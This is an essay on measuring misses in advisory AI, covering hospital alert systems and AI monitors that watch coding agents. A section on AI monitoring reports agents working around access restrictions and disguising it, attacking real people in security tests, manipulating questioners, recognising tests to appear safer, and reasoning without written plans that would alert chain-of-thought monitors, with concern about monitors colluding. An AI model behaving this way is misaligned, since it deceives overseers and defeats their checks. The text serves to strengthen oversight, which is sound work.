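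Small tremors are rarely followed by a large earthquake, so it would have been reasonable to say that one was unlikely. "No danger" was a much stronger claim, and it gave people a reason to skip a precaution they might otherwise have taken.

### What applies to trained staff

The public's tolerance of false alarms is a poor guide to how nurses will react. Someone who takes cover unnecessarily once every few years loses a minute, but a nurse may have to answer several false alarms a shift, so a hospital can't use the tornado surveys to defend a low alarm threshold. A hospital can also avoid the confusion seen in Venezuela more easily, because it can train its staff before it switches the alerts on.

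The lessons about counting alarms do apply to advisory AI. If a safety case records only whether a deterioration alert went out, an alert that rated a dying patient as a mild concern will count as a hit. Developers should report how often warnings gave the right level of urgency and how often they came early enough to use. They should also check whether signs that seem to confirm each other depend on one source, since one loose cable may make a patient's heart rate, breathing and oxygen level all look alarming.

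Tornado research has found that deaths fall as warning times rise to about 15 minutes, but longer warnings bring no further benefit, possibly because people decide that the danger has passed. Similarly, a nurse who gets an alert many hours before a crisis may dismiss it if the child looks well when she checks. The hospital could ask her to check again at set times instead of closing the alert after one visit.

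A delay like Valencia's could happen on any ward where a nurse needs a senior doctor's agreement before calling for help. The hospital can decide beforehand who may call without that agreement and what the message should tell the team to do.

False reassurance may be a greater danger in hospitals than in public warnings, because some clinical software routinely shows reassuring signals. A busy clinician could easily read a green signal from CONCERN or AI Consult as "no danger". A more cautious display would omit the green light and show the time of the last assessment and any missing data.

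## What changes when the AI watches other AI systems?

A deterioration alert leaves a few dozen patients unflagged at a time, while an AI monitor may leave millions of agent sessions unflagged, most of which no human will ever read. The company that runs the monitor has to decide how much reassurance to take from the lack of flags. It also has to allow for the possibility that the monitored system can tell when someone is testing it, a problem doctors never face.

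### How OpenAI's monitor works

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it watches the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach some of the company's internal systems, read the code behind its safeguards, and in some cases try to change it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the steps:

1. An agent finishes a session.
2. Within 30 minutes, a monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record. This includes the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their results, and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.
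3. The monitor looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, and gives any suspicious case a category and a severity level.
4. Staff investigate the suspicious cases.

In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, many of them caused by staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but that could still be thousands of sessions.

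The alerts were useful. One agent tried several ways around an access restriction, and tried to make them look less suspicious, before settling on a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Such incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

A monitor that reads finished sessions is good for this kind of learning, but it can't prevent harm that takes less than half an hour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that agents in one of its security tests acted against real people outside the task. UK AISI responded by adding monitoring of tests as they run.

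Some readers of OpenAI's account asked why anyone should trust the company's latest model to monitor copies of itself, since a scheming model might not report them. One of the monitor's developers agreed that collusion was a concern, but thought the strongest models were the best monitors on balance. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each session, including older models. Most of the misbehaviour it had seen came from agents too focused on finishing a task, and such agents would have little reason to protect one another.

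OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. Another reader objected that this is a weak test, because employees report only what they happen to notice. The number of reports matters too. If employees reported five incidents, a monitor that catches only 55% of incidents would still flag all five about one time in 20. Supporting a claim of 90% sensitivity would take about 30 reports, all caught, and the claim would apply only to incidents as noticeable as the reported ones.

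The developer replied that an agent would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and that its chain of thought would probably reveal the plan. Testing the monitor against deliberate concealment was still a high priority. The developer's reply was reasonable in March, but it depended on models writing their plans down.

### What zero alerts prove

The 3 ÷ n limit used for the Kenyan trial's count of zero also applies to a monitor, but a top-level alert requires both a serious event and a monitor that detects it. If r is the share of sessions with a serious event and s is the monitor's sensitivity, the chance of seeing no correct alert in n sessions is

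(1 − r × s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × r × s)

This falls below 5% when n × r × s is greater than about 3. Zero alerts therefore support a limit on the product of the two rates:

r × s < 3 ÷ n

To get a limit on r alone, one has to know s. For 10 million sessions without an alert, the limits are:

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on serious events per 10 million sessions |
|---|---|
| **90%** | about 3 |
| **50%** | 6 |
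| **10%** | 30 |
| **1%** | 300 |
| **Unknown** | No useful limit |

Monitoring more sessions doesn't solve the problem in the last row, because a monitor that cannot recognise a kind of misbehaviour at all will raise no alerts about it, even over a billion sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in real use. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

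A monitor can also mistakenly grade a top-level event as moderate, much as Google's system underestimated the earthquake in Türkiye. OpenAI's count of zero top-level alerts is therefore only as reliable as the grading of its 1,000 moderate ones. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but the agents are copies of a few models. Five months without a top-level alert from one model is weak evidence about its successor.

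The rate of misbehaviour found in AI agents can vary greatly with the source of the sessions examined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Among other things, the study checked whether agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging unapproved code. It found severe cases in 1.9% of about 5,000 sessions from a public dataset, and none in 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions.

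Transluce found no severe cases, so by the rule above, the event rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity is below about one in 1,200. If the judge caught only half the severe cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 600. Zhang designed the judge mainly to avoid false positives among severe cases, which often means missing more real ones. Even so, the two datasets differ so much that a company can't simply use another's base rate.

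### Ten serious events in ten million sessions

Suppose that ten of 10 million sessions contain a serious event, and that the monitor flags 90% of those sessions and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others.

| | Serious event | No serious event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| **No alert** | 1 | about 9,999,000 | about 9,999,000 |

Only one alert in 112 is correct. That would be intolerable on a hospital ward, but a company can manage it, because reviewing every alert at half an hour each takes about 500 hours, which is not long for finding nine serious events. The false-positive rate is also realistic, since 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions is fewer than one per 10,000 sessions.

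The reviewers may miss more events than the monitor does. The radiologists who missed 30% of cancers in their daily work were looking for something about as rare as a correct alert is here. If the reviewers did no better, they would recognise about six of the nine correct alerts and miss the other three, whereas the monitor missed only one of the ten events.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same monitor would produce 100,000 false alarms, far too many to read. A common score for monitors barely reflects this difference. In *monitoring monitorability*, OpenAI researchers multiply the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.25. The monitor scores 0.900 with 1,000 false alarms and 0.891 with 100,000. The score is useful for comparing how readable different models are, but a safety case also needs the expected number of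 alerts a week and the number of people available to read them.

Anthropic had to search on this scale after its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but someone had configured them wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for outside evaluators, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

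Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is one such incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, so Claude had to rule out nearly everything the scan flagged.

Finding all four again is encouraging but doesn't establish that the search has high sensitivity. A search that catches 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in 20. The January incident went unnoticed because the first search never covered its transcripts. Testing how well a model judges the transcripts it receives would not have revealed that gap.

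Outside assessors would therefore have to check coverage separately. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for evaluators who work inside AI companies, puts coverage first among six claims to test, ahead of whether the monitors can detect a rogue agent and whether anyone should trust them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests checking whether monitors cover calls between agents and any activity that involves sensitive data or the models' own files.

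### Would people catch more?

When a coding agent asks its user to approve a risky command, the user takes the monitor's place. Anthropic had already rated this check as weak, and in August 2026 it published a large test of it. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

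The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
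| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. As with faint cancers, people did worst on the cases that were also hard for the software. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, which is a small gain for the work of reading every prompt.

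The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like alert fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

These were permission prompts, not warnings. A prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, so it gives the user less reason to be suspicious than an alert gives a reviewer. We therefore can't infer from the study how many correct alerts a reviewer would dismiss. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code, although knowing that they were in a study may have made them more careful.

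In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Anthropic's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans its agent presents. This suggests that users can still exercise judgement when a decision is less routine, though it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since a plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous. A developer could try asking users fewer and larger questions.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work, and a model did the grading.

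Outside testing gives the classifier some support. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. An earlier version did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

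### When the monitor can block

Anthropic's classifier acts rather than advises. It blocks an agent's command and returns the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A company that lets a monitor block commands or end processes has to make a different safety argument than it would for a monitor that only advises.

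| | Monitor that alerts a reviewer | Classifier that blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Main claim** | Staff find serious misbehaviour soon enough to limit the harm | The software stops most dangerous actions, and its blocks do little harm |
| **Human links** | Attention, judgement and action, for every alert | Few, until the system asks the user |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | Some of a reviewer's time | Interrupted or unfinished work |
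| **Evidence needed** | Sensitivity, time to review, and how often reviewers act on correct alerts | Sensitivity, the rate of wrong blocks, and what agents do after a block |

Blocking has an advantage over later review when harm happens quickly. In one session at Anthropic, the classifier stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A reviewer who read the session half an hour later would have been too late to prevent the loss.

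But wrongly blocking a harmless action can also do harm. The earlier version of the classifier had two stages, the first of which blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. The second stage re-examined what the first had flagged, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At 0.4%, an agent that sends 500 commands to the classifier would have about two wrongly blocked. Usually the agent only has to try again, but a block halfway through a change to a live database could leave the data inconsistent, so the safety case has to cover what happens after a wrong block.

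Users may also give agents more freedom once the classifier is on, and Anthropic promotes it partly as a way to leave agents working for hours. In the experiment, testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands because people supervised them less, the benefit would disappear. Comparing miss rates can't rule this out, so a company should also count how many dangerous actions agents attempt before and after the classifier is turned on.

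Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its own experiment gives little support for that advice if users review by clicking through dozens of prompts. The advice makes more sense for a developer who examines one important change at a time, with the code open and nobody waiting.

### Deciding what counts as a real event

A hospital can usually establish afterwards whether a child had a cardiac arrest, but it is often harder to establish whether an AI agent misbehaved, even with a complete transcript. After receiving the same question hundreds of times, one of OpenAI's agents began replying with text designed to manipulate whoever was asking. OpenAI attributed this mostly to extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the attempt was serious. If experts disagree about a case like this, evaluators can't determine whether an alert about it was correct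 or a false alarm.

A monitor that accepts a model's own reasoning could mistake a serious event for an innocent misunderstanding. After the incident at UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

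Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A safety case can apply this principle by defining serious events by what the agent did, such as using a password without permission. Judgements about motive are still useful for finding the cause, but they are a poor basis for calculating a miss rate.

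### Shared blind spots

An agent and its monitor may have learned from much of the same data, and they may even be the same model. If one misjudges what a user has authorised, the other may make the same mistake. Using several monitors, as OpenAI does, helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and an older model from the same company may make many of the same errors. Giving monitors different information could help more. Anthropic's classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, so that the reasoning can't sway it towards a bad decision. OpenAI's monitor does read the agent's reasoning, and may catch bad intentions behind harmless-looking commands.

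However, reading a model's reasoning is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's finding that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models also got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did, though UK AISI still considers monitoring useful.

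OpenAI itself reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which argues that developers should publish regular measurements. This weakens the reply to the critics in March. An agent that can plan without writing is less likely to give itself away, so the monitor's sensitivity may fall even if the monitor doesn't change.

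*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which such monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits the relevant information, it includes the information in a form others can't easily understand, or the monitor reads it but draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor mainly helps with the third. The paper also found that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning, so the decline may not be inevitable.

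Another approach is to inspect the model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is putting more effort into tools for this because its newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. These tools use evidence that isn't in the transcript, so their errors should be more independent of those made by a monitor that reads text. A safety case would still need measurements of how often both miss the same event.

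### When the system recognises a test

A hospital's silent trial doesn't affect how a patient's infection develops, but an AI agent may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an invented company or an unusually tempting opportunity. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes how some models can use their ability to recognize tests to appear safer or less capable than they are.

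Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to detect when it treats a situation as a test. By the company's measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so, and this affected a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

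If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 43% of tests at random, the tests will find 57% of the misbehaviour they would otherwise find. A safety case could allow for that. But recognition probably isn't random, because the scenarios that give a model the best chance to do something terrible are also likely to look the most artificial. The tests could then miss nearly all of the worst behaviour. UK AISI advises caution about its own sabotage tests, because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

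Test awareness also affects the measurement of a monitor's sensitivity. The usual method is to plant test cases, often by telling an agent to misbehave, and count how many the monitor flags. An agent told to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted and hides it. The monitor, also a model, might flag a transcript more readily if it looks staged. Both effects would make the measured sensitivity too high, and the zero-alert formula would then give too low a limit on serious events.

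Real sessions avoid much of this problem, and Zhang chose them partly for that reason. But serious events are so rare in real use that a company may wait months for enough of them to estimate sensitivity. It will therefore still need planted cases, which it can make more realistic by inserting a harmful step into a copy of an ordinary session, as Apollo did in its attacks on Anthropic's classifier. The safety case should report sensitivity separately for real and planted cases, and name the versions of the agent and the monitor. The company has to measure sensitivity again whenever it replaces either one.

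## How can misses be found once the system is in use?

Before launch, a developer can measure an AI system's misses on old cases with known outcomes. This gets harder once staff start responding to the warnings, because their responses change both patients' outcomes and what gets recorded. An alert that misses many patients may then appear to have an excellent detection rate, and one that is preventing emergencies may appear to give a growing share of false alarms.

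### Misses that nobody looks for

Staff usually check only the cases that the software flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a hidden infection, and the software flags 500 patients. Staff test all 500 and find 60 infections. Of the 40 infected patients without an alert, only five become so ill that a doctor tests them anyway and finds the infection.

| | True number | Number the hospital knows about |
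|---|---|---|
| **Infected, with an alert** | 60 | 60 |
| **Infected, no alert** | 40 | 5 |
| **Sensitivity** | 60% | 92% |

The positive predictive value, 12%, is right, because staff tested everyone with an alert. But the sensitivity looks far too high, and it rises as the hospital searches less carefully for missed cases. Statisticians call this verification bias. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace it to work from 1983 on diagnostic tests whose results affect who gets a definitive check, such as a biopsy.

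### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning that works can look like a false alarm. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with alerts would have had a cardiac arrest, and staff prevent 20 of those arrests. The records will contain ten arrests and 90 apparent false alarms, so the positive predictive value seems to be 10% when it is really 30%. If staff later become overloaded and prevent only five arrests, the value appears to rise to 25%, even though the software has not improved.

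Prevented events also disappear from the count of hits, which makes sensitivity look too low. Unseen misses make it look too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Feng and colleagues simulated the monitoring of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, where clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for those at high risk. A simple check of the model's observed accuracy detected a decline affecting all patients faster than any other method, partly because positive predictive value dropped as soon as clinicians acted on the predictions. In other scenarios, this check was among the slowest methods.

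A hospital can try to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* did this for Epic's sepsis model by comparing nearly 15 months of records from before clinicians could see its scores with four months from after, so a seasonal change or a new treatment policy could distort the estimate.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

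Accuracy can also rise while patients do worse. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with poor prospects. These are the patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy. Here is the example with invented figures:

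| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months** | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| **Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months** | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| **AUC of the model** | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it, and 20 more of them die within six months. But the gap between the two groups has widened, so the model now ranks patients better. Anyone monitoring only its accuracy would think the launch had gone well.

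van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real wards are more complicated, but in the researchers' simulations it didn't take extreme treatment effects to produce harmful models with a higher AUC.

Most warning systems direct more care to high-risk patients. If the extra care works, the gap in outcomes between those patients and the others narrows and the AUC falls, so a hospital might withdraw an alert that was working. But the AUC can also fall if nurses who used to check on everyone now check only on patients with alerts, because some patients without alerts get worse. The hospital has to look at patients' outcomes to tell which has happened.

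Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, doesn't solve the problem. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes would have been the same either way.

Retraining on these records can make the software worse. A patient whom staff rescued after an alert appears in the data as someone who looked ill and came to no harm, so retraining may teach the new version to disregard the signs that led to the rescue. Missed cases appear as healthy patients. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a related weakness from the start. According to the University of Michigan, the model's developers defined sepsis onset as the time when a clinician intervened, so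 the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised rather than the cases they missed.

### Measuring accuracy before staff have acted

An alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be correct but is probably too late to be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how far the first Epic model's accuracy depended on such late scores. The study used 77,582 stays at Michigan's academic medical center, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. It treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

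| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All scores until discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Only those before that point and before the first such order** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so the hospital would have got about the same positive predictive value, 5%, by flagging patients at random.

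Some of the decline is to be expected, because any model has fewer test results to work with early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no information about clinicians' orders. When they removed scores made after the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that Epic's score partly reflects what clinicians already suspect, which reaches the model through data such as antibiotic orders. The study covers one medical center and the older version of the model, and a lactate test doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis.

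A safety case should count a warning as a hit only if it came before staff acted. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960 for Duke Health's sepsis model at four sites. Before relying on such figures, a hospital should find out whether they include scores made after treatment began. Similarly, a safety case for an AI monitor should not count flags raised after an employee reported the incident as hits.

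### Silent trials

A silent trial is the cleanest way to measure the software's own accuracy, because hidden warnings can't prevent events or change the records. But someone also has to check the cases the software doesn't flag.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on earlier cases but 0.50 on live ones, where it classed every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side, but adjusting for this barely helped. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG images, while some of the new ones were PNG files that hadn't been processed in the same way. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

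*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the software's output against what was actually wrong with the patients.

Patients in a silent trial still get their usual care. However, if a researcher sees a warning about a child in danger while there is time to help, saying nothing is hard to defend. The researchers should either agree beforehand when they will report a warning or keep the output locked until it is too old to act on. Locking it gives cleaner data and is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the warnings are any good.

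After launch, a hospital can run a new version silently alongside the current one. But alerts from the current version will keep changing patients' outcomes, so this test is less clean than the original silent trial.

### Reviewing cases without an alert

The most direct way to find misses in everyday use is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. In the infection example, 40 of the 9,500 patients without an alert were infected, so a reviewer who examined 500 of them would find about two on average. Two in 500 implies 38 misses overall, which is close to the actual 40. But a count this small is also consistent with anywhere from about five to 137 misses, which puts the sensitivity between 30% and 93%. Reviewing 2,000 cases would narrow this to roughly 45% to 79%, but would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes per case.

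The hospital will usually find more misses per hour by reviewing extra cases from just below the threshold, and it can weight the results to correct for the oversampling. It still needs to sample cases with the lowest scores, because a model that doesn't recognise an illness in some group of patients may give those patients very low scores.

Reading records does little harm, though it uses private information. A reviewer who finds someone still in danger has to tell the people treating them. But nobody could justify an invasive test such as a biopsy on a random sample of women with clear scans, so a screening programme has to count interval cancers instead, as MASAI did.

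Random review is much less useful for very rare events. If an AI company's agents do something serious in one session in a million, staff who read 10,000 random transcripts have a 1% chance of seeing a case.

### Staged or randomised rollout

To tell prevented events from false alarms, a hospital needs to compare similar patients with and without visible alerts. It can switch the alert on for a few wards at a time, in random order, while the software runs silently on the others. Suppose each group of wards generates 1,000 alerts, and a crisis follows 120 of the hidden ones and 90 of the visible ones. The positive predictive value, calculated from the hidden alerts, is 12%. Staff who saw the alerts prevented about 30 crises, which would be counted as false alarms in their own records.

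*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that alerts suit randomised trials particularly well because the software can suppress them in the comparison group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider randomisation the best test of safety, with only some caregivers getting access to the model.

Hiding alerts is defensible as long as patients still receive usual care and doctors are unsure whether the alerts help. This is a good reason to randomise at launch, when the hospital may not be able to equip every ward at once anyway. Once there is good evidence that the alerts help, hiding a warning about a patient at very high risk would be hard to justify, but the hospital might still randomise patients close to the alert threshold.

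### Seeded test cases

Airports test whether screeners miss threats by planting fake ones, an established method called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The airport knows how many fake threats it planted, so it can count how many were missed.

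In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of images contained a projected threat. Around 100 tests per person were enough for a rough comparison of screeners, as long as the images weren't too easy. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, required more than 200 tests each on average.

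The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats may not catch 90% of real ones.

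One reason may be that some projected threats look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that without the flaws, screeners would miss slightly more projected threats, 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

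Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep their covert tests. Screeners who only see projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected image, which is another way of relying on the absence of a warning.

A hospital can't safely plant a fake emergency on a busy ward, because a nurse who runs to it leaves real patients. It can instead test the software by replaying old cases, and test staff in drills. Planting fake cases is easier in radiology, where a scan takes a few minutes to read. Staff should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are, and the hospital must remove each one before anybody orders treatment. Planted cases can reveal misses only for the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant.

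### What to monitor

There is little research on how hospitals should combine these methods after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. A reasonable minimum for any advisory AI, shown here for a hospital, is to track five things:

| Measure | What to count | What can mislead |
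|---|---|---|
| **Alerts per person per shift** | Alerts from all systems, on average and on the busiest shifts | A ward average hides the nurse who gets most of them. |
| **Appropriate response rate** | Correct alerts acted on and, separately, false alarms dismissed | A combined rate can rise while staff dismiss more correct alerts. |
| **Time to response** | Share of correct alerts that bring someone to the patient within a set time | Clicking on an alert is not the same as helping the patient. |
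| **Correctness of overrides** | A random sample, judged by clinicians who don't know the outcome | An override looks worse to someone who knows that the patient died. |
| **Misses found by sampling** | Real events among randomly chosen cases without an alert | Incident reports include only the misses that somebody noticed. |

The hospital should set limits for these measures in advance and name the person who must act when one is crossed. It should also expect false alarms. If it checks all five measures every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit through random variation alone, it will get about three false alarms a year. Limits that are harder to cross would reduce that number but take longer to reveal a real problem.

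### When to reopen the safety case

Some changes should reopen the safety case even if all five measures look normal. A model update is the clearest example, but a new threshold or a new rule for muting repeat alerts can matter just as much. *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (2021) adds replaced equipment and revised clinical guidance to the list. Small technical changes count too, since a different file format made the kidney model useless.

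A new patient group is another reason to recheck the system's sensitivity. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that opens a cancer ward therefore can't assume that its old sensitivity figure still applies.

Reduced staffing may leave the software's scores unchanged, but it can make the earlier evidence about how quickly people respond less reliable. The hospital should measure response rates and times again at the new staffing level, and do the same when another system starts sending alerts to the same nurses. It doesn't need to repeat the silent trial unless the software, its data or the patients have also changed.

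*Deploying clinical machine learning?* also warns that there is no standard way to report or handle a missing output, even though clinicians may have come to rely on the system. A nurse may be unable to tell an alert system that has crashed from one that has found nothing wrong. The hospital should log every outage and count any crisis that occurs during one as a miss.

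## Who is responsible when advice is wrong, ignored or never given?

When a hospital finds that a problem was missed, it still has to decide who is responsible. Responsibility can mean accepting blame, explaining to the family what happened, paying compensation or preventing a repeat, and these needn't all fall to the same person. A hospital may owe compensation for a nurse's mistake even if nobody thinks she deserves blame. The developer may be the only one who can correct the software, whoever was at fault.

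### What each party could have known

A fair answer depends on what people knew or could have found out at the time, and on what they had the power to change.

| | User | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice followed** | Could check it against the patient, given enough time | Could measure how often staff accept wrong advice | Could test where the software errs and tell customers |
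| **Right advice ignored** | Could read the alert, if it stood out from the false ones | Could count the alerts each person receives | Could cut false alarms and needless repeats |
| **No warning given** | Often had only the patient's appearance to go on | Chose which routine checks to keep | Could measure misses and make outages visible |

Users are most responsible for following wrong advice when it was easy to check. A pharmacist who dispenses ten times the normal dose because the software recommended it has made a serious mistake, since the normal dose is basic knowledge. It is harder to blame a junior doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis when her employer gives her five minutes per patient.

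Ignoring correct advice tends to look worst in hindsight, because the record contains both the warning and the click that dismissed it. An investigator may not see the 24 false alarms the same nurse answered earlier. She may still have been wrong to dismiss the alert, but a hospital that let the false alarms accumulate made her mistake more likely and could have foreseen it.

When the software fails to give a warning, the user bears little responsibility unless she skipped a check that was still her job. If the hospital had removed the check from her duties because it relied on the software, the hospital should be responsible for that decision. A hospital that accepts a developer's honestly reported sensitivity of 80% needs another way to find the other 20% of patients with the condition.

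### Who ought to answer?

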